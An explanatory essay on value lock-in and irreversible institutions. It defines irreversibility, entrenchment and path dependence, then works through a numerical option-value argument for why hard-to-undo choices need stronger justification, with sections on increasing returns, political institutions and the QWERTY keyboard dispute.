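# Value lock-in and irreversible institutions: why choices that are hard to undo need stronger justification

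## What does it mean for a value or an institution to be locked in?

Value lock-in is an event after which the values of those with the power to shape a society stay within a much narrower range than the one that seemed possible before. It is the extreme case of an ordinary tendency for property arrangements, laws and customs to be easier to set up than to remove. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have each developed terms to explain this tendency, and their work has led to the argument that choices later people will find hard to undo need stronger justification than choices they can soon reverse.

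Suppose a town owns a field and can either lease it to a farming company for ten years or grant it to the company permanently. The field would look the same at first under either contract, but the contracts differ in what has to happen before the townspeople can use it for something else. They only have to wait for the lease to end, whereas the grant continues unless they buy the field back at a price the owner will accept or persuade a legislature to take it and pay compensation.

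### Degrees of irreversibility

Taken literally, "irreversible" could describe every loss or almost no change at all. Any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in *Irreversibility* (2010). But with enough time, energy and money, somebody could in principle undo the effects of almost any change. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) raises both problems. Scientists often leave the word undefined. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) examined 91 articles that made substantive use of the idea and found that about three quarters didn't define it. The review still identified two senses across the articles. In the categorical sense, no reversal is possible at all, as with an extinct species. In the relative sense, a change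 is irreversible on some timescale that people care about but might reverse on a longer one.

Choices about institutions are nearly always irreversible only in a relative sense. It is still physically possible for the town to recover its field. A workable definition is that a choice is irreversible if later people cannot undo its effects, or if undoing them would be so difficult or expensive that they probably will not. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree, which depends on how difficult or expensive reversal would be, who could carry it out, and how long the arrangement lasts if nobody does.

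Suppose a town grants a field to a company and later wants it back for a park. By then, the company may have built barns on the field, borrowed against it and hired people who moved to be near it. Besides requiring the town to pay the purchase price, undoing the grant would disrupt all of those plans, even if everyone agreed that a park was the better use.

It matters who could reverse an arrangement, because the people who suffer from it often cannot end it. Pols and Romijn therefore define irreversibility relative to a party, which may be one person or the whole of humanity. A new law can be irreversible for an individual but reversible for the government that passed it. When the last speaker of a language dies, the loss is irreversible even for all of humanity working together.

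Duration by default is where the lease and the grant differ most. The lease ends on a known date without anybody lifting a finger, while the grant ends only if somebody acts. But an expiry date helps only those who will be around to see it. The government of Tanzania gave foreign investors leases of 99 years on land that smallholders had been farming, and Pols and Romijn argue that such a lease may not be an irreversible change for the country but certainly is one for the farmers, because it will outlast them. (They set the threshold at the lifetime of the affected party, which is a choice, though a reasonable one.)

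An arrangement can score low on one of these measures and high on another. Even a short lease can have effects that are very hard to undo. If the company strips the topsoil during its ten years, the soil does not come back when the contract ends. Irreversible changes are not always harmful, however. Pols and Romijn count education among the changes that may be both irreversible and a clear improvement.

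### Entrenchment

An arrangement is entrenched when something makes it harder to change than it was to adopt. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish two kinds of entrenchment. Formal entrenchment works through a legal rule, as when a legislature passes a statute by simple majority but includes a clause requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal it. Functional entrenchment works through interests, costs or power, without such a rule. Their main example of functional entrenchment is Social Security, the public pension programme of the United States. Congress could repeal it like any other statute, but the programme created a large group of beneficiaries with strong reasons to defend it. President Franklin Roosevelt had this in mind when he boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

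Political actors who want to lock in a policy can often choose between formal legal devices and measures that create a constituency for keeping it. Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that holds power briefly and wants its climate policy to survive. It could seek a constitutional amendment or an unrepealable statute, or it could set up a market in emissions permits, so that the firms holding permits lobby to keep the system. Courts and legal scholars scrutinize the formal devices and mostly ignore the permit market, though the coalition might see them all as ways to get the same result.

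A law can last a long time without being entrenched. Laws against homicide have lasted because nearly everybody still wants them, and a majority would enact them again today. On a sceptical view, Social Security persists because organised beneficiaries keep it in place, even though a present majority might not enact it again in its current form. Whether it persists for that reason or because most people still want it is an empirical question.

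"Harder to change" also needs a baseline. Lawyers sometimes use an ordinary majority vote as the baseline, and by that measure the US Constitution is obviously entrenched. This is much less clear if the baseline is how hard the Constitution was to adopt, since the supermajorities needed to amend it may be no harder to get than the ones needed to adopt it. (Levinson and Sachs note an exception, the unamendable guarantee that each state has an equal vote in the Senate.) By the adoption baseline, an arrangement is entrenched if it is harder to leave than to enter. A treaty that took thirty years to negotiate and would take thirty more to undo is therefore not entrenched, even though it is close to irreversible for the people living under it.

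### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. The economist Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, uses the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. More than half of the world's railway routes have a gauge of 1.435 metres. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he used it for the first modern railways without working out what width would suit them. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but new lines copied the gauge of the lines they connected to. As a result, trains that run at 300 kilometres an hour now use a gauge that came from horse-drawn coal carts.

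In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) describes path-dependent outcomes as the results of processes that are "unable to shake free of their history". Scott Page (2006) distinguishes cases in which the past affects what happens next from cases in which it affects where things end up in the long run. In his example, the discovery of gold in California changed which parts of the American West settlers filled first, but people would probably have moved from Ohio to California sooner or later without it. Early events can therefore have effects that last for decades but eventually disappear.

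Lock-in is a narrower idea than path dependence. A model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, which Puffert describes, shows the difference. Two techniques, A and B, compete for adopters. At the outset, some adopters get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the others get 8 from A and 10 from B. Each technique also becomes worth one point more for every ten people who have already adopted it. At first everyone chooses the technique they prefer, and the lead passes back and forth depending on who happens to turn up. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its extra popularity is worth more than the two-point difference in taste, so even those who prefer B do better with A, and everyone picks A from then on. The process was path-dependent from the beginning, but it locked in only when the lead passed 20.

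The same distinction applies to the field. Suppose the council approved the contract by one vote because a member was ill that evening. Under either contract, what grows on the field next spring depends on that accident. Under the lease, the council votes again in ten years and the accident may stop mattering, but under the grant it has ruled out most of the possible futures for the field.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman turn this into a general definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would make extremely durable institutions possible. For them, some feature of humanity's long-term future locks in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

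- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and only a much reduced set of possibilities still has a non-trivial probability.

Finnveden and colleagues define *global value lock-in* similarly. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterward, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. The term also covers a lock-in that eventually ends, provided that it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

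Value lock-in goes beyond entrenchment as lawyers discuss it. Levinson and Sachs take people's preferences as given and ask whether an arrangement stops a majority from getting its way. In value lock-in, the preferences themselves stop changing, so there may be no frustrated majority.

Both definitions are deliberately written in terms of probabilities. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because "impossible" raises the question of who has which options, which is hard to answer when the agents in charge were created with a dislike of certain changes. They admit that their own definition does not separate a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long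 time and would still listen to a new argument, but is unlikely to hear one that changes its mind. Most people would want to treat those two cases very differently.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but prefers a different term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape, when escape is possible in some of the cases that worry him most. For example, a powerful group might keep shaping society in a certain way indefinitely; its members could change their minds and change the society, but they never do. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, also discusses stricter cases, such as AI-enforced agreements that continue after both parties have come to regret them.) He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects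 that could easily not have occurred, that should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how valuable we should expect the future to be. On this view, there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and other path dependence, because nothing specifies how large a drop in uncertainty must be to count as "significant".

### The argument for a stronger case

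With these terms in hand, the central argument is short:

1. The people who adopt an arrangement may be wrong about it.
2. Later people may learn that they were wrong.
3. If the arrangement has become entrenched, the error outlasts its discovery.
4. So an error costs more when the arrangement is entrenched than when people can correct it.
5. So the case for adopting an arrangement that will become entrenched must be stronger than the case for adopting one that later people can undo.

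Suppose that in the fourth year the town discovers that the field sits on its best source of clean water. Under the lease, the town must live with its bad decision for six more years. Under the grant, it must do so until it can afford to buy its way out, which may never happen. The original mistake and the evidence that exposed it are the same in both cases.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about knowledge, and step 3 is a claim about power. In step 3, someone knows about the error but either lacks the means to correct it or thinks doing so would require too great a sacrifice. MacAskill's cases fit this step a little awkwardly, because the people who could correct the error may never see it as one, and those who do may have no say. Step 5 moves from the harm errors do to what the people making the choice owe others. It doesn't specify what a "stronger" case is, and it could be at least three things.

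Stronger justification can mean higher confidence. The town might lease the field if farming looks somewhat more likely than not to be the best use, but insist on near-certainty before granting it away. International environmental law contains a related idea in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This lowers the evidence needed for prevention and makes it harder to justify pressing on while the science is unsettled.

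A demand for *more inquiry* concerns what the council does before it votes. It might survey the ground, consult a hydrologist, and perhaps try the lease first. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle of paying a premium to keep the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in. He finds that the National Environmental Policy Act and other American federal statutes implicitly reflect the value of keeping options open, which economists call option value. Demanding inquiry is different from demanding confidence, because a council can feel certain after an afternoon's thought, or study a field for five years and end up less sure than when it began.

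On one reading, stronger justification means justification to more people. A ten-year lease mostly affects people who can vote on it or complain about it, but a perpetual grant also binds their grandchildren, so the council must have reasons that those grandchildren could accept too. Concern for future generations is one of the usual motives for precautionary principles, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. A council could be confident and well informed and still fail this test if all the grant's benefits, such as a large payment this year, went to people now living. The test is hard to apply. The unborn cannot be consulted, so somebody has to guess at their interests, and it is unclear how many generations the guess should cover. *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice* (2025) lists how far into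 the future such justice extends as a fundamental open question.

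## Why should a choice that cannot be undone need a stronger case?

Economists have worked out one version of the argument exactly. They begin from cost-benefit analysis, in which a planner approves a project if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that this test approves some irreversible projects too early. Henry (1974) showed the same in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* and a companion paper on what he called the irreversibility effect. Arrow and Fisher imagined a virgin redwood forest that a planner could either keep as wilderness or open to logging. If the planner does not yet know what the forest is worth but expects to find out, logging it now removes the chance to decide with that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher argued that this loss should count against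 logging.

### The result in two periods

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the result with two periods and one yes-or-no choice. x₁ is 1 if the planner goes ahead in the first period and 0 if she holds off, and x₂ is defined the same way for the second period. Irreversibility means that x₁ = 1 forces x₂ = 1, while a planner who holds off at first can still go ahead later. The project yields u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, where θ stands for whatever the planner doesn't know at the start but learns between the two periods.

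Going ahead at once is worth V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)], where E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. The value of holding off depends on what the planner will be able to do next:

- Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], if the choice is now or never.
- Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)], if she can postpone the project but will know no more later than she knows today.
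- Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)], if she can postpone it and will have learned θ by then.

In both of the last two lines, "max" means that she picks the better value of x₂. If she learns θ first, she can pick the best action for each θ instead of having to take the same action whatever θ is. Learning can't leave her worse off on average, because she could always ignore what she learned and do what she would have done without it.

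The decision rule uses three differences between these values. *Net present value* (NPV) is V(1) − Vⁿ(0), which ordinary cost-benefit analysis calculates. *Simple option value* (SOV) is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the value of being able to carry out the project later even if the planner learns nothing. *Quasi-option value* (QOV) is Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the value that learning has for a planner who has waited.

A planner who expects to learn should go ahead now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides turns this into Traeger's rule:

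NPV > QOV + SOV

The ordinary test required only that NPV > 0. Since neither option value can be negative, the new test is never easier to pass, and it is harder whenever the chance to postpone or to learn has value.

### A rule that looks good and should still wait

Suppose a town council is considering a permanent rule that reserves a field for farming. The rule yields 2 now. In the next period it yields +10 if the rule is good, which has a probability of 0.6, and −10 if it is bad. Having no rule yields 0. The units are arbitrary and nothing is discounted. By the next period, the council will know whether the rule is good or bad.

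- Adopting the rule now is worth 2 + (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 4. Never adopting it is worth 0, so NPV is 4.
- Holding off and then adopting it without having learned anything is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2, so SOV is 2.
- Holding off and then adopting it only if it is good is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6, so QOV is 6 − 2 = 4.

QOV and SOV add up to 6, which is more than the NPV of 4, so the council should wait, even though the rule is more likely to be good than bad and easily passes the ordinary test. By waiting, the council gives up the 2 that the rule would have yielded in the first period, but it avoids a 0.4 probability of losing 10, which is worth 4.

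The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar conclusion about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck (1990) had already pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending is a sunk cost that the firm could have delayed while waiting for news about prices and markets. Dixit and Pindyck compare the opportunity to invest to a financial option, a right to buy something later at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up this option, and they count its loss as part of the cost of investing.

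Dixit and Pindyck's "option value" is a different quantity from QOV, despite the similar names. It is the value of the council's best choice when it can wait and learn, minus the value of its best choice when it must decide now or never. Here that is 6 − 4 = 2, whereas QOV is 4. Traeger shows that the two quantities coincide only in special cases, contrary to Fisher's (1997) argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they are equivalent. Dixit and Pindyck's figure already subtracts what the council gives up by waiting, so the council should wait whenever it is positive. A council that compared their 2 with the NPV of 4 would adopt the rule by mistake.

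### How much stronger the case has to be

If "stronger justification" means higher confidence, the example shows how much higher it must be. Let *p* be the council's confidence that the rule is good. Adopting the rule now is worth 2 + 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 8, which is better than never adopting it when *p* is above 0.4. Waiting is worth 10*p*, so adopting now is better than waiting only when *p* is above 0.8. When *p* is between 0.4 and 0.8, adopting the rule now is better than never adopting it, but waiting is better still.

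Few rules are completely permanent, so suppose that the council can return a bad rule to 0 in the next period with probability *r*. Adopting the rule now then beats waiting if

2 > 10 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

The left side is the cost of waiting, and the right side is the expected loss that waiting would avoid. Rearranging the inequality shows that the council needs *p* to be above 1 − 0.2/(1 − *r*).

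| Chance of undoing a bad rule (*r*) | Confidence needed to beat never adopting | Confidence needed to beat waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 or more | no threshold | no threshold |

This doesn't require a line between reversible and irreversible choices. The burden of justification falls as reversal gets more likely, slowly at first and then quickly. Once the probability of reversal, *r*, reaches 0.8, the council may as well try the rule, whatever it believes about it.

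The +10 does not appear in the inequality because the council collects it whether it adopts a good rule now or next period. However large the benefit of a permanent rule, it is therefore not a reason to adopt the rule today. A defender of the rule would have to show that waiting would lose a lot, that failure is unlikely or mild, or that the council could repair it. The size of the possible loss, however, matters a great deal. If a bad rule caused a loss of 100 instead of 10 and nobody could undo it, the council would need a confidence of 0.98 that the rule is good before adopting it now.

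### What the result needs

The result holds only if the council is uncertain, will learn more before its next decision, and can bear the loss from delay. Without uncertainty, the council has no reason to wait. If it were sure the rule was good, it would get 12 by adopting it now and 10 by adopting it later.

In this model, irreversibility raises the burden of justification only if the council can learn something by waiting, which is the condition people most easily forget. Suppose the council will know no more next period than it does today. QOV drops to zero, so waiting is worth only the SOV of 2, while adopting the rule now is worth 4. The council should therefore adopt the rule now, even though it is just as permanent and just as likely to be bad as before. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if further information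 cannot resolve the ignorance.

Most learning is partial. Suppose the council can commission a survey that gives the right answer about the rule with probability *a*, and that it will adopt the rule only if the survey is favourable. Waiting is worth 6*a* − 4(1 − *a*), or 10*a* − 4, which exceeds 4 only if the survey is right more than 80% of the time. So the council shouldn't wait for a survey that is right 75% of the time, even though it would be informative.

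Acting now can also be the better choice if waiting loses enough benefit. If the rule yielded 5 in the first period instead of 2, adopting it now would be worth 7 and waiting would still be worth 6. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay sometimes means losing the chance to act. The example doesn't include that risk or any harm that becomes permanent while the council waits.

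Another assumption, made in *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989), is that the planner learns the same amount whether or not she develops the land. The paper's example is a wild perennial relative of corn, found by a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow, and research on the plant would show whether they could, provided its habitat survived. Using figures they acknowledge are partly hypothetical, Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a 25% chance of any such benefit. They put the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. The option value was still $0.328 billion, and development made sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. So it can be worth waiting for information even when it will probably favour development.

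This assumption often fails for institutions. A town may be able to find out how a rule works only by living under it, so the council would learn nothing by waiting. If it adopted the rule permanently, it would learn how the rule works but could no longer act on what it learned. The best choice in the example would be a version of the rule that the council could drop without any loss. That version would yield 2 now and 6 on average next period, for a total of 8, compared with 6 for waiting and 4 for the permanent rule.

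Economists have rarely estimated quasi-option value, so its size in real decisions remains unclear. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Another study it describes surveyed only 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation they implicitly required for committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement on average. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that quasi-option value is always large or always small.

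### When more learning favours using things up

When a choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for waiting. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that a planner who would wait when she expects a little information would also wait when she expects more.

Many choices come in degrees, however, and for these the answer depends on how the planner's later beliefs affect the marginal value of the first-period choice, meaning what a little more of it adds to later welfare. Under Epstein's condition, more expected information raises the best first-period amount if this marginal value is a convex function of those beliefs and lowers it if the function is concave. If the function is neither, the effect can go either way.

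His example of a planner who can pave farmland for highways shows why this often gives the expected result. An extra acre left unpaved is valuable later if the news favours farms. If the news favours highways, the planner paves the acre then and has lost nothing in the second period by leaving it. The acre's later value therefore never falls below zero, which makes it convex, so a planner who expects to learn more paves less.

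Saving is different, because the prospect of learning can make a person spend more now even though that spending is irreversible. Epstein considers a person who spreads her wealth over three periods and will learn something about the return on her savings before she decides how much to save the second time. The prospect of learning makes her save more if her relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes risk, is below 1. If it is above 1, she saves *less*, because she will be able to invest more wisely later and so can worry less about the future and spend more today.

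Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that such exceptions are narrow. One exception is a firm that must order machinery before it hires workers. If flexibility is measured as the range of output the firm could still produce, the firm does move towards flexibility when it expects to learn more. They accept the savings case, but trace it to a strong preference for even consumption over time, which their simulations separate from dislike of risk. They regard this as a special case because standard cost-benefit analysis adds up benefits across periods.

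This preference may be less unusual for institutions. Someone who cares more about each generation having a fair share than about the total has something close to it. Such a person could reasonably conclude that wiser successors need to be left less land, or fewer open questions. Epstein's first result still holds for a permanent rule that the council either adopts or doesn't, but it is less conclusive about how much of the common land to grant or how large a majority to require for repeal.

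### Sunstein's two conceptions

Cass Sunstein applied this reasoning to law. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) sets out his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should give something up to stay flexible when a harm is irreversible and they don't know how large or how likely it is. They may give up money or accept some other burden that a precaution imposes.

Sunstein objects that every loss is in a sense irreversible, so the principle has to say which harms count. Permanence alone isn't a reason for much caution, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent and few people mind. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he concludes that people who worry about irreversible harm are best understood as meaning one of two things.

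The first is option value, as Arrow and Fisher meant it. Sunstein applies the idea well beyond environmental policy. A judge who decides a case narrowly leaves the wider question open for later courts, but whoever decides the next case has more work to do. A couple has reason to do far more to keep their options open before marrying if divorce is difficult than if it is easy.

The second conception is the loss of something irreplaceable. People who mourn an extinct species do not think a large enough payment would replace it, because they do not value the species in the way they value money. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, meaning different in kind. They are not infinitely valuable, and people often trade them off against other things. But someone who treated a wild river as equivalent to its price, or to an artificial watercourse built in its place, would misunderstand why others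 care about it.

Each of these conceptions can apply without the other. A company that builds a specialised factory has sunk its money irreversibly, but nothing unique is lost. Now suppose a council knows for certain that a resettlement plan will scatter the last community that speaks a language. The council has nothing to learn by waiting, so quasi-option value is zero, but the loss would be irreplaceable.

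Option value is a better reason than irreplaceability for placing a higher burden of justification on institutions in general. It applies to any arrangement that people may come to regret, such as a water tariff, and it explains why the burden should rise as reversal gets harder. Irreplaceability adds weight in particular cases, and it still applies when there is nothing left to learn. But Sunstein concedes that irreplaceability does not point to any particular approach. It can also favour whatever already exists, because a village commons is unique and so is a great estate that someone later proposes to break up.

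American courts have had to decide how much weight to give irreversibility. Some appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable, so they favoured orders to stop a project. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in the 1980s and told judges to weigh the harms on each side. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, Judge Stephen Breyer gave a narrower reason for stopping work when officials have not first studied the consequences. Officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one that has barely begun, so a late study may change nothing. In the example, *r* starts to fall as soon as building starts, even though the legal power to stop stays the same.

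### From land to moral error

Arrow and Fisher's planner is unsure what a forest is worth, and in the simplest models she finds out by a known date whatever she does. A society unsure whether an arrangement is unjust has no such date. People may still disagree once they know all the facts, and some of what they take for moral progress may be a change of fashion. In the example, the survey was worth waiting for only if it was right more than 80% of the time, and it is a lot to expect one more round of moral argument to be that reliable.

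The news can be less accurate and still justify waiting if the arrangement will last. Suppose the effects of the rule go on for fifty periods, so that a good rule yields 500 in total and a bad one loses 500. Adopting it now is worth 102, and waiting for one period is worth 500*a* − 200, so waiting is better if *a* is above about 0.604. At 0.6, the news would be too weak to change the council's mind, so almost any evidence that could change its mind is worth one period's delay. This is the strongest reason to apply the result to moral questions, because the loss from a short delay stays the same while the harm from a lasting wrong keeps growing. But the council can repeat the calculation next period, and may go on postponing for as long as fresh evidence could still change its mind.

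A harder problem is that other people will make the later decisions. QOV can't be negative in Traeger's model because the person who decides later has the same aims as the person who decides now, and makes good use of what she has learned. But if the later council chooses correctly only half the time, whether through prejudice or because an interest group has captured it, leaving the decision to that council is worth 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1. That is less than the 2 from committing now to adopt the rule next period, so the freedom to decide later is a disadvantage. Sunstein calls the benefit of committing in advance "precommitment value" and gives constitutions as an example, since a society that adopts one gives up flexibility in order to live under firm rules. Whether people have the right to bind their successors is a separate question from whether they would benefit from doing so.

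The calculation also puts everything on one scale, where a gain of 10 cancels a loss of 10. That is acceptable when the stakes are crops and timber. If the bad outcome is that a minority loses its rights, many people would refuse to weigh that loss against higher harvests for everyone else. The council could score the loss at −100 instead and demand 98% confidence, but the people who choose that number may not be the ones who would suffer.

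The dependence of the burden on *r* carries over best, and *r* is especially easy to overestimate for moral error. A council might reason that most voters today would repeal an unjust rule, put *r* at 0.75, and adopt the rule with a confidence of only 0.2. But the voters who will decide on repeal will have grown up under the rule, and some of them will have profited from it. If *r* was actually 0.25, the council needed a confidence of 0.73.

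## How do institutions, and property above all, become hard to undo?

The chance of undoing a bad rule usually falls with time. A council can easily drop a rule that is a week old, but after thirty years people have arranged their lives around it, and some have paid for the position it gives them. Many arrangements also become more useful as more people adopt them, so anyone who leaves gives up a lot. Property adds a further difficulty because ending a right takes something away from its holder.

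### Increasing returns

An arrangement has increasing returns when each person who adopts it makes it more attractive to the next. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't care which side of the road they use. Once slightly more drivers happen to keep left, keeping left becomes safer, so others join them until everybody does it. Something as small as a dog running into the road might have created that early majority. After everybody keeps left, paying a few drivers to keep right would cause accidents without changing the convention.

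In Arthur's model of two competing technologies, A and B, half of the adopters prefer each one, and they arrive in an unpredictable order. Whether the early back-and-forth ends in lock-in depends on the returns:

- With constant returns, a technology is equally useful however many people have it. Everyone follows their own taste, and the market shares settle at about half each.
- With diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies use up the best dam sites. If A gets far enough ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, which pulls the lead back.
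- With increasing returns, a large enough lead keeps growing, and one technology takes the rest of the market.

In the earlier example, each side preferred its technology by 2 points, so either technology locked in once its lead passed 20, and each had an even chance of winning. Now suppose B's supporters prefer it by 4 points. A then needs a lead of more than 40 to lock in, while B still needs more than 20, so A wins about one time in three. An observer who knows everyone's tastes can calculate these odds but can't predict which technology will win.

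The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.01 with each adoption, and B is worth 8 at first but gains 0.05. The first adopter takes A, and so does everyone after her. After a thousand adoptions, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 58 if everyone had adopted it instead, but nobody has, so it is still worth 8. Each adopter chose the technology that was worth more to her at the time. A government could have steered the market to B at the start by paying the first 40 adopters a total of about 41. After a thousand adoptions of A, it would have to pay 240 people a total of about 1,446.

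Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than his models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. Conditions then change, but users and their equipment have adapted to the old technology, so a better one can't get started. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system. Institutions probably follow this pattern more often than that of the dog in the road. The founders of a land registry or a pension scheme may have chosen sensibly and still left their successors with something that no longer fits.

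But increasing returns don't always end in lock-in. If the gains from further adoption level off, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

### From technologies to politics

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that political institutions are at least as prone to increasing returns as technologies are. He starts from four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified, all of which a public land registry would have:

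- *Set-up costs.* Surveying every plot is expensive, but adding one more sale to the register is cheap.
- *Learning.* Clerks and lawyers get better at using the system they have.
- *Coordination.* Banks lend more readily against registered land once most land is on the register.
- *Expectations.* Owners register because they expect courts and future buyers to look there.

People's expectations can lock in an arrangement before it has any other advantage. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) argues that even rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse.

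Institutions also reinforce one another. Pierson draws on the economic historian Douglass North, who observed that if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Someone who wanted to end piracy would then face opposition from the shipwrights, moneylenders and harbour towns that depended on it.

Power is a source of increasing returns that Arthur's model doesn't include. A group that holds authority can use it to change the rules in its own favour, which gives it more authority. Pierson argues that a small advantage can grow in this way until the losing side stops contesting it, at which point the inequality is both greater and harder to see. A law also applies to everyone in the territory, whether or not they approve of it, and people can't leave as easily as an employee can leave a bad boss.

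Pierson thinks that the ways markets correct a bad path work less well in politics. Badly designed legislatures rarely face the kind of competition that takes customers away from badly run firms. Voters find it hard to tell which of many policies caused a result. Politicians have short time horizons, and the decision rules of most political institutions favour the status quo.

His evidence that political organisations persist comes partly from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who traced 58 American voluntary associations that had once enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex associations). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least 50 years, and 10 were still above it when she wrote. This is weaker support for increasing returns than it first appears, because Skocpol counted only associations that had already become very large, and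 three quarters of the older ones had fallen below the threshold. The survivors may also have lasted because people still wanted what they offered.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known supposed case of inefficient lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). On his account, typists learned QWERTY because employers had it, and employers bought it because typists knew it. David believed that the rival layout August Dvorak patented in 1936 was faster, but it never caught on. He cited US Navy experiments in which the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's layout was recovered within ten days of full-time work (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021).

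The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the typing experiments in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The ergonomic studies they cite put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at about 2% to 6%. Galbraith and Kay, in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), report that Lieutenant Commander Dvorak himself wrote a 1944 Navy study that favoured his keyboard, and that a government trial with 20 typists in 1956 found no case for changing.

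Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY was a very good design for the first typewriters, whose metal typebars tended to jam when a typist struck two neighbouring ones in succession. Such pairs come up 146 times in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that QWERTY was a sensible choice in the 1870s. It can't show that QWERTY was still the best layout once machines had changed, but the typing trials give little support to the idea that the world has lost much by keeping it.

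Liebowitz and Margolis objected more generally in 1995, in an argument Pierson discusses, that path dependence matters only if somebody could have done better with the information available at the time. They argued that such cases should be rare, because investors can profit by backing whatever will be better in the long run. In the example above, a company that owned B would accept a loss of 41 on its first 40 customers to win the next thousand. Arthur's model rules this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology.

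Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for a fairer system of land law. The investors in the objection also need secure property rights and capital markets, which are themselves institutions that somebody had to establish. This seems right, so the objection is much weaker for institutions than for keyboards. But Liebowitz and Margolis are right that survival is not evidence of inferiority. Anyone who calls an old institution a mistake has to compare it with a real alternative and account for what the switch would require.

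The case for a higher burden of justification rests only on the claim that arrangements tend to become harder to leave as time passes. It holds whether or not QWERTY was a mistake. A council choosing between two land registers often can't predict which will work better, but it can often see that either would be very expensive to replace after thirty years. It therefore has reason to compare them carefully before it builds one.

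### How the price absorbs the privilege

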